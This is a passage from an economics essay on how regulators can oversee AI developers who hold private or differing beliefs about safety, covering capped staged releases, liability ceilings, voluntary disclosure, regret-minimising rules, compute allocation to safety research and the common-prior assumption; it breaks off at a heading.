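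The running figures show how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally important periods and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe. In the first period, the developer can release the system to a share of users. The chance that this reveals whether the system is safe is the square root of that share, so a release to a quarter of users has a 50% chance. Benefit and harm are proportional to the number of users, and the developer keeps all the benefit and pays for all the harm. It can withdraw the system after the first period.

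| Developer's probability of "unsafe" | Share of users it chooses | Society's expected gain, as the regulator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 0.18 |
| 8% | 46% | 0.11 |
| 6% | 100% | −0.20 |

A developer that differs from the regulator by only two percentage points tests on nearly three times as many people, even under full liability.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise, it caps the number of test users at the level it considers best, which is 17% here. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on at least that many people, so they all test up to the cap, and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. In the second stage, everyone sees the results, and the regulator either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't have to commit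 to anything in advance, because at each stage it does what it then thinks best. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer exceeding the cap would work equally well, so the problem is specific to taxes at a flat rate per user.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company voluntarily choosing a limited test. The rule is less convincing for catastrophic harm, which a cap on the number of users may not limit. If a release is irreversible, a limited test has no value in their model, and the regulator must again compare expected harm with expected benefit.

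The tests here produce evidence that neither the developer nor the regulator had before, rather than sorting developers. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability for actual harm works well if developers know much more than the regulator and the two disagree little. The regulator therefore has to judge whether a confident developer has better information or is merely more hopeful.

### Liability with a ceiling

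Liability uses the developer's knowledge because the developer weighs its own estimate of the harm against its profit. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on actual harm fail when they cannot exceed the company's revenue, even if everyone agrees about the risk, but that the two-stage rule still works under the same limit.

A ceiling on liability also affects how much a company tries to find out. In Poggi and Strulovici's *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020), a firm has a private opinion about its product's risk and can pay for more evidence before deciding whether to launch. It pays a penalty only if damage occurs, and the maximum penalty is less than the damage. A firm that always faces the maximum will investigate too little if the ratio of that penalty to its profit is lower than the ratio of the damage to the social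 benefit. The regulator can encourage more investigation by reducing the penalty for firms that had stronger evidence of safety at launch.

Suppose a firm earns 1 from a launch, thinks its product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and can pay at most 3. For 0.1, it can run the test that raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and launch only after a pass. Its expected profit is:

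| | Launches immediately | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 in every case | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Penalty of 3, waived after a passed test | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If the penalty is the same in every case, the firm doesn't run the test, and society's expected loss is 1.1. The waiver makes testing worthwhile for the firm, and society's expected gain is 0.51. The regulator cannot raise the penalty above 3, so it can only lower the penalty for firms that took more care.

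Poggi and Strulovici prove that a regulator can do just as well by publishing one schedule of penalties as by asking each firm for its opinion of the risk before the firm starts investigating, and agreeing a penalty accordingly. The revelation principle might suggest the second approach. Under any published schedule, firms that are more worried about their product gather more evidence before launching.

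The schedule works only if the regulator can find out, after the damage, what evidence the firm had. Poggi and Strulovici mention a case in which California made the paint maker Sherwin-Williams pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint the industry sold decades earlier. The outcome depended on what the paint makers knew or should have known. A firm that expects such a case may keep its research secret or avoid doing it. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds both tendencies when sellers are fully liable for harms that nobody could have known about before the first customers suffered them. Sellers then have reason to test too much in secret, so that they can fix or drop a harmful product before the public notices, but also to test too little, in case a whistleblower leaks a bad result.

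### Developers who do not know their own margin

According to the classic theory of liability, a firm takes the right amount of care if it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Polinsky (1987) points out in *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* that this holds only if the firm knows, before it decides whether to act, how large the loss would be, and few AI developers know how large the loss from a catastrophe would be.

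Licences have a similar weakness, because Singh and colleagues assume that providers know their own type. Suppose a provider in the 30-test example thinks its failure rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. It has an 11% chance of passing, which gives the licence an expected value of 2.6, so it pays the entry cost of 1. If its beliefs are accurate, half of such entrants are non-compliant. The entry cost doesn't deter them, so only the test keeps them out. It still stops nearly all of them, since a system that fails 15% of the time has only a 0.8% chance of passing.

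The licence gives an uncertain provider a reason to find out more. Entering with a failure rate of 15% loses 0.82 on average, so learning its true rate beforehand is worth up to 0.41 to the provider. This incentive works only on providers that know they are uncertain. A provider that is wrongly certain its failure rate is 5% sees no reason to check before it enters.

### Advice from firms with something to gain

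A regulator can also ask developers what they know. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model a regulator that must decide whether to approve an innovation using only firms' claims, which it cannot check. It cannot charge the firms, pay them or commit to a rule in advance. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. If the regulator approves the innovation, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market.

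In this model, an incumbent that is the only firm gives honest advice, because its profit and the public benefit both rise with the quality of its product. With a rival, the incumbent keeps quiet about a good innovation if the rival would win the new market. A rival that would win always recommends approval, even if its product is harmful, because it earns nothing without approval. A regulator that would prohibit the innovation without further information should therefore listen only to the incumbent.

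The table gives an example in which each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As more firms compete, the innovation becomes more valuable and less likely to be approved. Callander and Li see the same pattern in the 1930s, when the radio company RCA told American regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. Restrictions then held FM back for well over a decade. If the regulator's default is to approve, competition creates the opposite problem. Some rival nearly always recommends approval, so harmful innovations get through.

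The finding about a single firm does not apply to AI safety, because an AI system can be both profitable and dangerous. In the running example, an unsafe developer without competitors still gains 0.5 from release, so it would recommend release. The warning about competition is more relevant, but it depends on firms staying silent when they have nothing to gain. With three or more well-informed firms, there is another equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and the regulator can detect a single liar. Callander and Li set it aside because it requires firms to lobby without benefiting.

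### Why voluntary disclosure stays incomplete

A developer that can prove its claims has a stronger reason to disclose what it knows. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each wants the regulator to believe that its score is high. If all of them are silent, the regulator assumes the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing its score, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 25. Those above 25 publish next, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, the regulator would not need to compel disclosure, because it could assume that any silent developer had a score near 0.

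Even a modest drawback to publishing stops the process early. If publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets, developers that score below 20 stay silent. The regulator assumes a score of 10 for all of them and cannot tell a 19 from a 1. Silence is also harder to interpret if a developer may not have run the test.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from other markets and finds that unravelling is often incomplete. Sellers publish flattering facts, delay or bury the rest, and make products harder to compare. Makers of healthy food tend to label it voluntarily while makers of unhealthy food often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. Mandatory disclosure can also backfire. After American health care providers had to publish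 report cards, some selected their patients to improve their results.

In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to hand a decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. Even this partial disclosure improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it helped less when most systems were poor. Participants who saw both facts avoided the poor systems but were too cautious, handing over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A regulator with expert staff should make better use of full information than these consumers did. Still, the result suggests that a few compulsory, comparable facts can be more useful than a long report whose contents the developer chooses.

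### What rivals learn

Information that a developer publishes for its regulator also reaches its competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. Each state decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. Giving up more makes it less likely to win, but also makes its technology less likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

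Revealing capabilities can make a race between states safer or more dangerous, depending on how close they are. If states discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they discover they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and a state values a rival's success at only a tenth of its own, the leader accepts a 44% chance of disaster when it is ahead by 0.5 and an 89% chance when it is ahead by 0.1.

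Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Publishing them makes the race safer on average if a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning. In more decisive races, secrecy is safer. Their historical cases include the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Open information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik that they were close behind, and they sped up.

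The players in this model are states, and they reveal their capabilities rather than their safety margins. The model still gives some support to Anthropic's argument that publishing evidence about its research pace could speed up other companies, but it doesn't support withholding that evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The regulator could then see how close the leading developers are before deciding whether to publish.

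## Rules that need no agreed probabilities

The licences in the previous section deter unsafe developers whatever share of developers is unsafe, provided every mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Some economists apply the same idea to the regulator's whole decision. A regulator that cannot defend any prior can list the cases it considers possible and choose the rule with the best guarantee across them all.

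### Worst cases and regret

One measure of a guarantee is the *worst-case payoff*, the lowest payoff a rule can give in any of the listed cases. Under the *maximin* criterion, a regulator picks the rule with the highest worst-case payoff. The other common measure is *regret*, the difference between the payoff the regulator gets and the best it could have had if it had known the developer's type. A regulator can choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

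In the running example, allowing the system leads to a loss of 0 if it is safe and 20 if it is unsafe, while intervening leads to a loss of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The regulator can lose at most 20 by allowing and 1 by intervening, so intervening is the maximin choice. These losses are measured against the best action for each type, so they are also the regrets, and intervening is also the best choice under the regret criterion.

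The regulator can reduce its maximum regret slightly by randomising. If it allows the system with probability y, its average regret is 20y when the system is unsafe and 1 − y when it is safe. The maximum is lowest when the two are equal, at y = 1/21, where it falls from 1 to about 0.95.

The two criteria give different advice when payoffs are measured from a fixed starting point. Suppose stopping a system is worth 0, releasing a safe one is worth 1 and releasing an unsafe one is worth −20. The regrets are the same as before, so the lottery still has the smallest maximum regret. But stopping guarantees 0, while any chance of release could lead to a worse outcome. A regulator using maximin would stop every system that might do net harm, however large its possible benefit. Regret is the more reasonable measure because it counts a lost benefit as a mistake.

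Guarantees are attractive because some mistakes lead to much larger losses than others. A regulator that stops every system can lose at most 1 per system. A regulator that believes 2% of systems are unsafe and allows every system expects to lose 0.4 per system, but it will lose 4 per system if the true share is 20%.

### A regulator judged in hindsight

Officials may also minimise regret to protect themselves. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that knows the range of possible values of an innovation but not their probabilities. The true value eventually becomes public, and critics then compare the regulator's decision with the one that would have been best. The regulator can approve the innovation partially, for example only in some markets or after a delay.

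Let m be the innovation's highest possible value, l its lowest, and v₀ the value of doing without it. If v₀ lies between the other two, the extent of approval that minimises maximum regret is

(m − v₀) / (m − l).

With m = 1, l = −20 and v₀ = 0, the answer is 1/21, the same as in the lottery. So a regulator that fears criticism will restrict or delay a product even if it expects to learn nothing in the meantime.

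Malladi thinks this helps explain why FDA reviews took anywhere from a week to 82 months after companies had submitted all their evidence, even though nearly all drugs that got that far were approved. Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approving a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor objected that if anything went wrong, people would say they had rushed.

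In a fuller version of the model, firms run costly trials and can hide their failures. If critics also blame the regulator for the cost of those trials, its best rule gives some approval even to firms that show no evidence. The rule may never give full approval, even to a firm willing to prove its product is better than the existing one. Malladi suggests that this is why regulators like *regulatory sandboxes*, which let firms try out products under limited permission, even when they don't speed up learning.

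This is a better explanation of how officials behave than a guide to how they should. A regulator that minimises criticism serves the public only if critics weigh mistakes as society would. In the model, people still learn the quality of a rejected product, perhaps because another country approved it. But if an AI system is never released anywhere, nobody may find out that it was safe, so critics would mostly see wrong approvals. Partial approval has the same weakness as other limited releases, because a few customers might cause all the harm.

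### When the regulator does not know how the developer learns

A developer learns about its technology as it builds it, and a regulator may have no idea what the developer will discover or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across every way the developer might learn. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, development is irreversible, and the developer decides when to stop. Even when both hold the same beliefs about the technology, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, for instance because it bears only part of the harm. The regulator can charge the developer any amount based on how far it goes.

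A fixed fee and a hard cap on development give the regulator the best guarantee. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing extra to continue, so it stops only if its own findings are bad enough. The regulator, being more cautious, would then want it to stop too. At the cap, the developer must stop, however optimistic it is. Under this rule, the developer's private findings can only help the regulator, so the worst case is a developer that learns nothing. No other rule does better in that case, so none can guarantee more.

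An invented example shows what can go wrong without a cap. Both sides start out 60% sure that the technology is beneficial. If it is, each unit of development is worth 1 to the developer and 1 to the public. If it is harmful, each of them loses 1 per unit, and the public also loses a tenth of the square of the total number of units. The rule with the best guarantee is a fee of 1 and a cap of 5 units.

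Suppose the regulator instead charges a tax of 0.3 per unit with no cap. A developer that learned nothing would not start, because it would expect to gain only 0.2 per unit. But suppose the developer has an early test that exposes a quarter of harmful technologies. If the test finds nothing, the developer becomes 67% sure that the technology is beneficial. Its expected gain rises to 0.33 per unit, which is more than the tax, so it develops as far as it can. The table shows the public's expected payoff, including what the developer pays, if development can reach 100 units.

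| | Developer learns nothing | Developer has the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.3 per unit, no cap | 0 | −243 |
| Fee of 1, cap of 5 units | 1 | 1.75 |

Without a cap, a better-informed developer can be much more dangerous than an ignorant one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under a wide range of such rules, the worst way for a developer to learn is to find either proof of harm or nothing, and to become just optimistic enough to continue each time it finds nothing. The public, with the same belief, would rather stop, and its losses can grow without limit as development continues. This kind of learning is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster makes them look safer. A tax that rises steeply enough with the level of development also prevents these losses, and a hard cap is the extreme case of such a tax.

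But the cap also stops a developer with excellent evidence that its technology is beneficial, because the regulator cannot tell whether the developer's confidence is justified. A regulator that learns something itself can move the cap. The speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo later proposed move it both as time passes and as the technology advances. These limits are still the best policy if waiting also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

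### Caps and taxes when some users are more dangerous

A cap can also be the safer choice when a regulator does not know which users cause the harm. In the model that Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, uses, the regulator knows how strongly people want a product and how much harm an average person causes per unit. It doesn't know whether the keenest users are also the most harmful. It may set any schedule of prices, however complicated, yet the best guarantee comes from a simple ceiling on how much each person can use. (For products that benefit others, such as vaccines, it comes from a minimum.)

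Suppose a keen customer uses 10 units of a product and a casual one uses 2. The harm per unit averages 1, but one of the two customers may cause 2 per unit and the other none. A tax that makes each customer use 2 units less reduces total use from 12 to 8, and so does a ceiling of 6. The total harm is:

| | Keen customer is harmful | Casual customer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 4 |
| Tax | 16 | 0 |
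| Ceiling of 6 | 12 | 4 |

The ceiling has the better worst case because it restricts the customer who uses the system most. If the regulator knows that keener users tend to be less harmful, it can rule out that worst case, and the best rule becomes a uniform tax equal to the average harm per unit.

Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, can be made into methamphetamine, so American law limits how much one person can buy in a month. A tax would work less well because methamphetamine makers would pay it. The same reasoning favours capping each customer's use of an AI model's riskier abilities if the people who most want them include those who would misuse them. A cap doesn't help if one use is enough to cause a catastrophe. The regulator also needs an estimate of average harm, which it may not have for new AI systems.

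Kang's result differs from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities. Weitzman assumed that the regulator knew the probabilities of different costs and benefits, and found that the choice between them depended on how steeply marginal costs and benefits changed with quantity.

### What a regulator can promise about risk and delay

Proposals to slow AI development often promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit the delay so that a rival cannot catch up. Gan studies whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

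The scenario is the one described earlier, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed. In that time, a company goes from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project also judged that strict risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. This is a modelling assumption, as are other inputs, such as computing power doubling every six months.

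In the scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies, and no stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months. Whether the regulator can promise to meet both limits depends on the lowest productivity of safety research that it cannot rule out, given here as a share of the assumed productivity.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot exclude | Can it promise both? |
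|---|---|
| Below 57% | No, whatever rule it uses |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% or more | Yes |

The 57% is the minimum time that the necessary safety research takes at the assumed productivity, 17.2 months, divided by the 30 months available.

If productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure, the regulator can keep both promises by having the company put all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original development schedule a year late with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed figure, 7.5 months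 of pure safety research is enough. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8% if productivity is exactly as assumed.

The plan depends on early safety research remaining useful for later, stronger models. If half of the knowledge from that research is lost, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. The ceiling also protects less than it seems to. If the three companies together ran the maximum permitted risk for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's chance of catastrophe is much lower only because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

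Regulators could instead fix how companies divide their computing power. The dates would then be certain, but the risk would depend on how well safety research works. One rule reserves 25% of computing power for safety research and cuts the share for building stronger models from 50% to 7.7%. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development would leave the company with each dangerous model for longer.

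### One fixed rule for 13 technologies

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to calculate how much a regulator loses by fixing the division of computing power before it knows how safety research works. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. These shares are assumptions too, though Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. The regulator may take away up to 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months.

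Gan considers 13 possible technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether its productivity depends on the company's total computing power. They also differ in whether safety research makes models more capable and whether danger continues after the final stage of development. The regulator must choose one set of shares for all 13. Its regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would be under the best fixed shares for the actual technology.

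In the ten technologies where safety research does not also make models more capable, the chosen rule's regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. Regret stays below 0.3 points even when the regulator is allowed to impose several times the costs on customers. The rule's cost and delay are the same in all ten technologies, and the ranking of the rules within the cost limit barely changes.

If safety research makes models more capable and customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends, the maximum regret rises to 5.9 points. Development then takes less time and customers lose less than the regulator planned for, so a regulator that knew this would have required more safety research. Finding out in advance whether safety research makes models more capable would remove the 5.9 points of regret, but finding out whether the research is productive would not reduce the maximum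 at all. A regulator that promises a risk ceiling and a deadline, however, most needs to know whether the research is productive.

A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. In Gan's baseline technology, the best fixed shares only reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If danger continues after the final stage, the chance is above 99% under the chosen rule, and regret is small because the best fixed rule would hardly do better. A regulator that reported only its regret would give a very misleading impression of safety.

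### Too much caution, and hidden priors

Critics say worst-case rules are too cautious, which is a fair criticism of maximin because it can stop a very useful system over a remote possibility of harm. The criticism is less fair to adaptive caps, which let development continue and loosen when the evidence is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves judged in June 2026 that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

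A second, more serious criticism is that a regulator that claims to need no probabilities may just be putting them into its list of possible cases. Under Malladi's formula, the regulator should approve 17% of full use if the worst possible harm is 5, 4.8% if it is 20, and 0.5% if it is 200. Because the result depends only on the extreme cases, an official who adds one far-fetched disaster to the list can change the decision as much as one who changes a prior.

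The regret-minimising lottery also implies a prior. A regulator minimising expected loss would be willing to use the lottery only if it put the probability of "unsafe" at exactly 1/21. That number comes from the payoffs, not from evidence about the system. If the possible harm doubled to 40, the implied probability would fall to 1/41, even with no evidence that the system had become safer. A regulator with even modest evidence about the probability should use that evidence.

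Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap depends on an explicit prior probability that the technology is beneficial. In the example above, the best cap is zero if both sides put that probability at 50%, 5 units at 60%, and about 13 at 70%. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in a regulator that trusts probabilities about what it will learn itself but plans for the worst about what the developer will learn. Their approach is still useful, because a regulator may have some basis for estimating how dangerous a technology is but none for guessing what a company's private tests will show.

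Gan's promises require agreement on the minimum effect of safety research instead of a full set of probabilities. To promise both the ceiling and the deadline, a regulator must be sure that a month of ordinary safety research removes at least 5.8% of later danger. If it cannot rule out that safety research achieves nothing, no rule can guarantee the ceiling.

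## Whether regulator and developer can be assumed to share a prior

Most of the models so far assume a common prior. The exceptions are the worst-case rules and the model in which developers are sincerely more optimistic than the regulator.

A common prior lets each side work out what the other believes. In the safety-report game, unsafe developers file 45% of the time because they know that the regulator starts with a 10% probability that a developer is unsafe, and that filing at this rate makes that probability exactly 1/21 after a report. If they thought the regulator started at 8%, they would file 57.5% of the time. A regulator that knew this but really started at 10% would put the probability that a filer was unsafe at 6.0% and block every filer, including the safe ones.

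A shared prior also provides a single measure of welfare. The lottery that allows just under 20% of filers cuts the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.72 per developer, but only for someone who thinks that 10% of developers are unsafe. For someone who thinks the share is 1%, the expected loss is 0.79 under the lottery and 0.2 if everyone is allowed. Without a shared prior, expected loss is undefined until someone chooses whose beliefs to use in calculating it.

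### Why economists assume it

Harsanyi held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Starting from this view, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

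To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between the developer and the regulator. Given M, the developer might have observed any of several things, but its posterior probability of "unsafe" must be the same number, q, after each of them, because that posterior is common knowledge. The probability of "unsafe" given M alone is an average of these posteriors, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, it equals the regulator's posterior, r. If the two share a prior, the probability given M has only one value, so q = r.

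People can reach such agreement by talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes a 1982 extension by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, in which two people repeatedly tell each other their posteriors until they agree. Suppose the regulator and the developer both start at 10%. The developer's private test has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which lowers its estimate to 2.7%. The regulator's own, independent test has a ratio of 3, which raises its estimate to 25%. Once each announces its estimate, the other can work out the ratio behind it, and both arrive at 7.7%. They now agree that the regulator should intervene, although neither has shown the other any data. This requires the developer to be honest, and a developer that wants approval would prefer to announce a lower number.

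Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Suppose a developer accepts that it is optimistic because optimists are the people who found AI companies. That selection effect has no bearing on whether its system is safe, so on Hanson's argument it gives the developer no reason to estimate a lower risk than the regulator does.

### Objections

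The usual objection to assuming a shared prior is that informed people routinely disagree in public. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argues that an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world. He also asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

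Others doubt that the assumption means anything. In 1987 Aumann argued that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept equilibrium as a consequence. Gul (1998) replied in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that this depends on how one reads the model. On one reading, the players really did go through an earlier stage in which they had beliefs but no private information. Gul considers this un-Bayesian and finds it odd that players would hold beliefs about their own actions at that stage. On the other reading, the model describes only the players' current beliefs, including those about each other. The earlier stage then never happened, and it is unclear what sharing a prior would mean.

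Aumann answered that the common prior assumption "expresses the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". One can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, that this merely restates Harsanyi's doctrine.

Morris's objection is weaker than it looks, because Aumann's theorem needs more than a common prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in the proof, including that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates by Bayes' rule. If any one of the four fails, people with the same prior can disagree openly. A regulator and a developer that disagree openly may therefore still share a prior.

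Gul's point is harder to answer for AI than for drugs. A drug agency and a drug company can both reasonably start from the success rate of thousands of earlier products. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and by the time a regulator reviews a system, the developer has already worked on it for months. A legislature could create something close to a real prior stage by writing a starting probability into the rules before anyone trains the system, but choosing that number would be a political decision.

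Modellers can also drop the assumption of a shared prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that relaxing it does not make every outcome possible. The regulator's calculation still holds, because p* does not depend on the developer's beliefs.

### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

Suppose that the developer is unsure of its own margin and has a prior of 1%, while the regulator has a prior of 10%. Both see the same test result and agree that its likelihood ratio is 4. The developer's posterior is then 3.9% and the regulator's is 30.8%. If p* is 4.8%, the developer thinks the regulator should allow the system, while the regulator thinks it should intervene, even though they agree about the evidence, the benefit and the harm.

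In this example, any evidence with a ratio between 0.45 and 4.95 leaves the regulator and developer on opposite sides of the threshold. Stronger evidence leads them to the same decision, as the table shows for several independent results, each with a ratio of 4.

| Results seen | Developer (starts at 1%) | Regulator (starts at 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 64.0% |
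| 3 | 39.3% | 87.7% |

After two such results, the regulator and the developer both favour intervention, even though the regulator's odds are still 11 times the developer's. Priors therefore matter little when there is plenty of evidence, but a great deal for rare catastrophes or when the tests are not really independent.

### A developer that misjudges the regulator

Even when the two sides don't disagree about the system, the regulator may intervene against a safe one because the developer misjudged the regulator's prior. Suppose a developer knows that its system is safe. Preparing a release costs it 0.3, and approval is worth 1. For another 0.1, it could first run the test that raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The developer believes that the regulator's prior probability that the system is unsafe is 2%, below the threshold for intervention, so it skips the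 test and expects to gain 0.7. The regulator's prior is in fact 10%, so it intervenes, and the developer loses the 0.3 it spent on preparation.

If the developer had known the regulator's prior, it would have run the test. A pass would have lowered the regulator's probability that the system was unsafe to 1.2%, and the developer's expected gain would have been 0.5. The regulator loses from the misunderstanding too. If 10% of developers are unsafe and none of them runs the test, the regulator blocks them all and loses 0.9 per developer. If they all ran it, the regulator would lose 0.29 per developer. It could avoid most of this loss by publishing its prior and its threshold.

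It is hard to predict when governments will restrict AI systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models had already been released, so the order was not the kind of restriction the survey asked about, but a developer planning a release would have wanted to foresee it.

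### Beliefs about beliefs

The surprised developer was right about its system but wrong about what the regulator believed. Game theorists call a belief about the system *first-order*, a belief about the other side's first-order belief *second-order*, and so on, and they call the whole sequence a *belief hierarchy*. A Harsanyi type represents an entire hierarchy with one label, and in 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed how to build a single space of types that covers every consistent hierarchy. Every level follows from one probability distribution if the two sides share a prior, but otherwise the modeller has to specify the levels separately.

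The higher levels can change what people do, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with what he called the electronic mail game. The following version uses invented numbers. Two national regulators can each suspend a system. If it is unsafe and both suspend it, each gains 1. If only one suspends it, that one loses 2, because the developer moves its business to the other country. If both suspend a safe system, each loses 1. A regulator that lets the system run gets 0. The system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and only the first regulator finds out whether it is.

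If the system is unsafe, the first regulator's computer automatically emails the second. The second computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to 1% of messages. On average the computers send 100 messages.

Neither regulator ever suspends the system. If the second regulator has received no email, it can be almost certain that the system is safe and that the first regulator will carry on, so it carries on too. If the first regulator has sent its email and heard nothing back, either the email or the reply got lost. The email is slightly more likely to be the one that got lost (50.3%), because a reply can get lost only if the email arrived. So there is a better than even chance that the second regulator has received nothing and will carry on. Suspending would lose 2 in that case and gain at most 1 otherwise, so the first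 regulator carries on as well. If the second regulator has received one email, it can reason the same way about its own reply, and the argument repeats at every step. Even after 100 messages, when both know that the system is unsafe and know that the other knows, each carries on.

A public announcement would make the danger common knowledge, and joint suspension would then be an equilibrium. Even without an announcement, each regulator could suspend as soon as it learned of the danger if the loss from suspending alone were only 0.5. Governments that want to act together can therefore compensate whichever of them suspends first.

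Real officials would probably act after the first few confirmations. *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and is less important than people claim, and the Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* also argues at length against its importance in explaining social behaviour. The game is more useful as a warning about joint action where going first carries a heavy penalty than as a forecast of what regulators would do.

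Differences in priors need not matter to a regulator that can stop a system by its own order, using evidence the developer cannot influence. The regulator compares its own posterior with p*, and the developer's opinion matters only as possible evidence. The developer's beliefs matter when the regulator relies on something the developer does, such as staying away, running a test or handing over data. Other governments' beliefs matter when a suspension in one country prevents little of the harm.

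A threat can fail if the regulator is wrong about what the developer believes. Suppose a regulator threatens to ban a system unless the developer discloses its data. Disclosure lowers the developer's payoff by 0.3 and a ban lowers it by 1, so the developer gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the regulator will carry out the threat. The regulator believes the developer puts this chance at 50%, and commits itself to carrying out the threat. The developer actually puts it at 20% and refuses. The regulator then has to impose a ban that neither side wanted. If it had known the developer's estimate, it would have demonstrated its resolve first or made no threat.

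AI systems that bargain on behalf of different owners could have the same problem, since nothing ensures that separately built systems start with the same priors. Their designers could agree beforehand on a formula that turns data both systems can see into a probability. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would not work, because each would gain by distorting its report. Similarly, a regulator and a developer could agree before a test on the likelihood ratio each result will carry. That wouldn't give them the same prior, but each could then predict how the other would react to the result. Hedoin reinterprets the common prior in a similar way, as *symmetric reasoning*, in which people know that they would draw the same conclusions from the same public facts.

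### What surveys show

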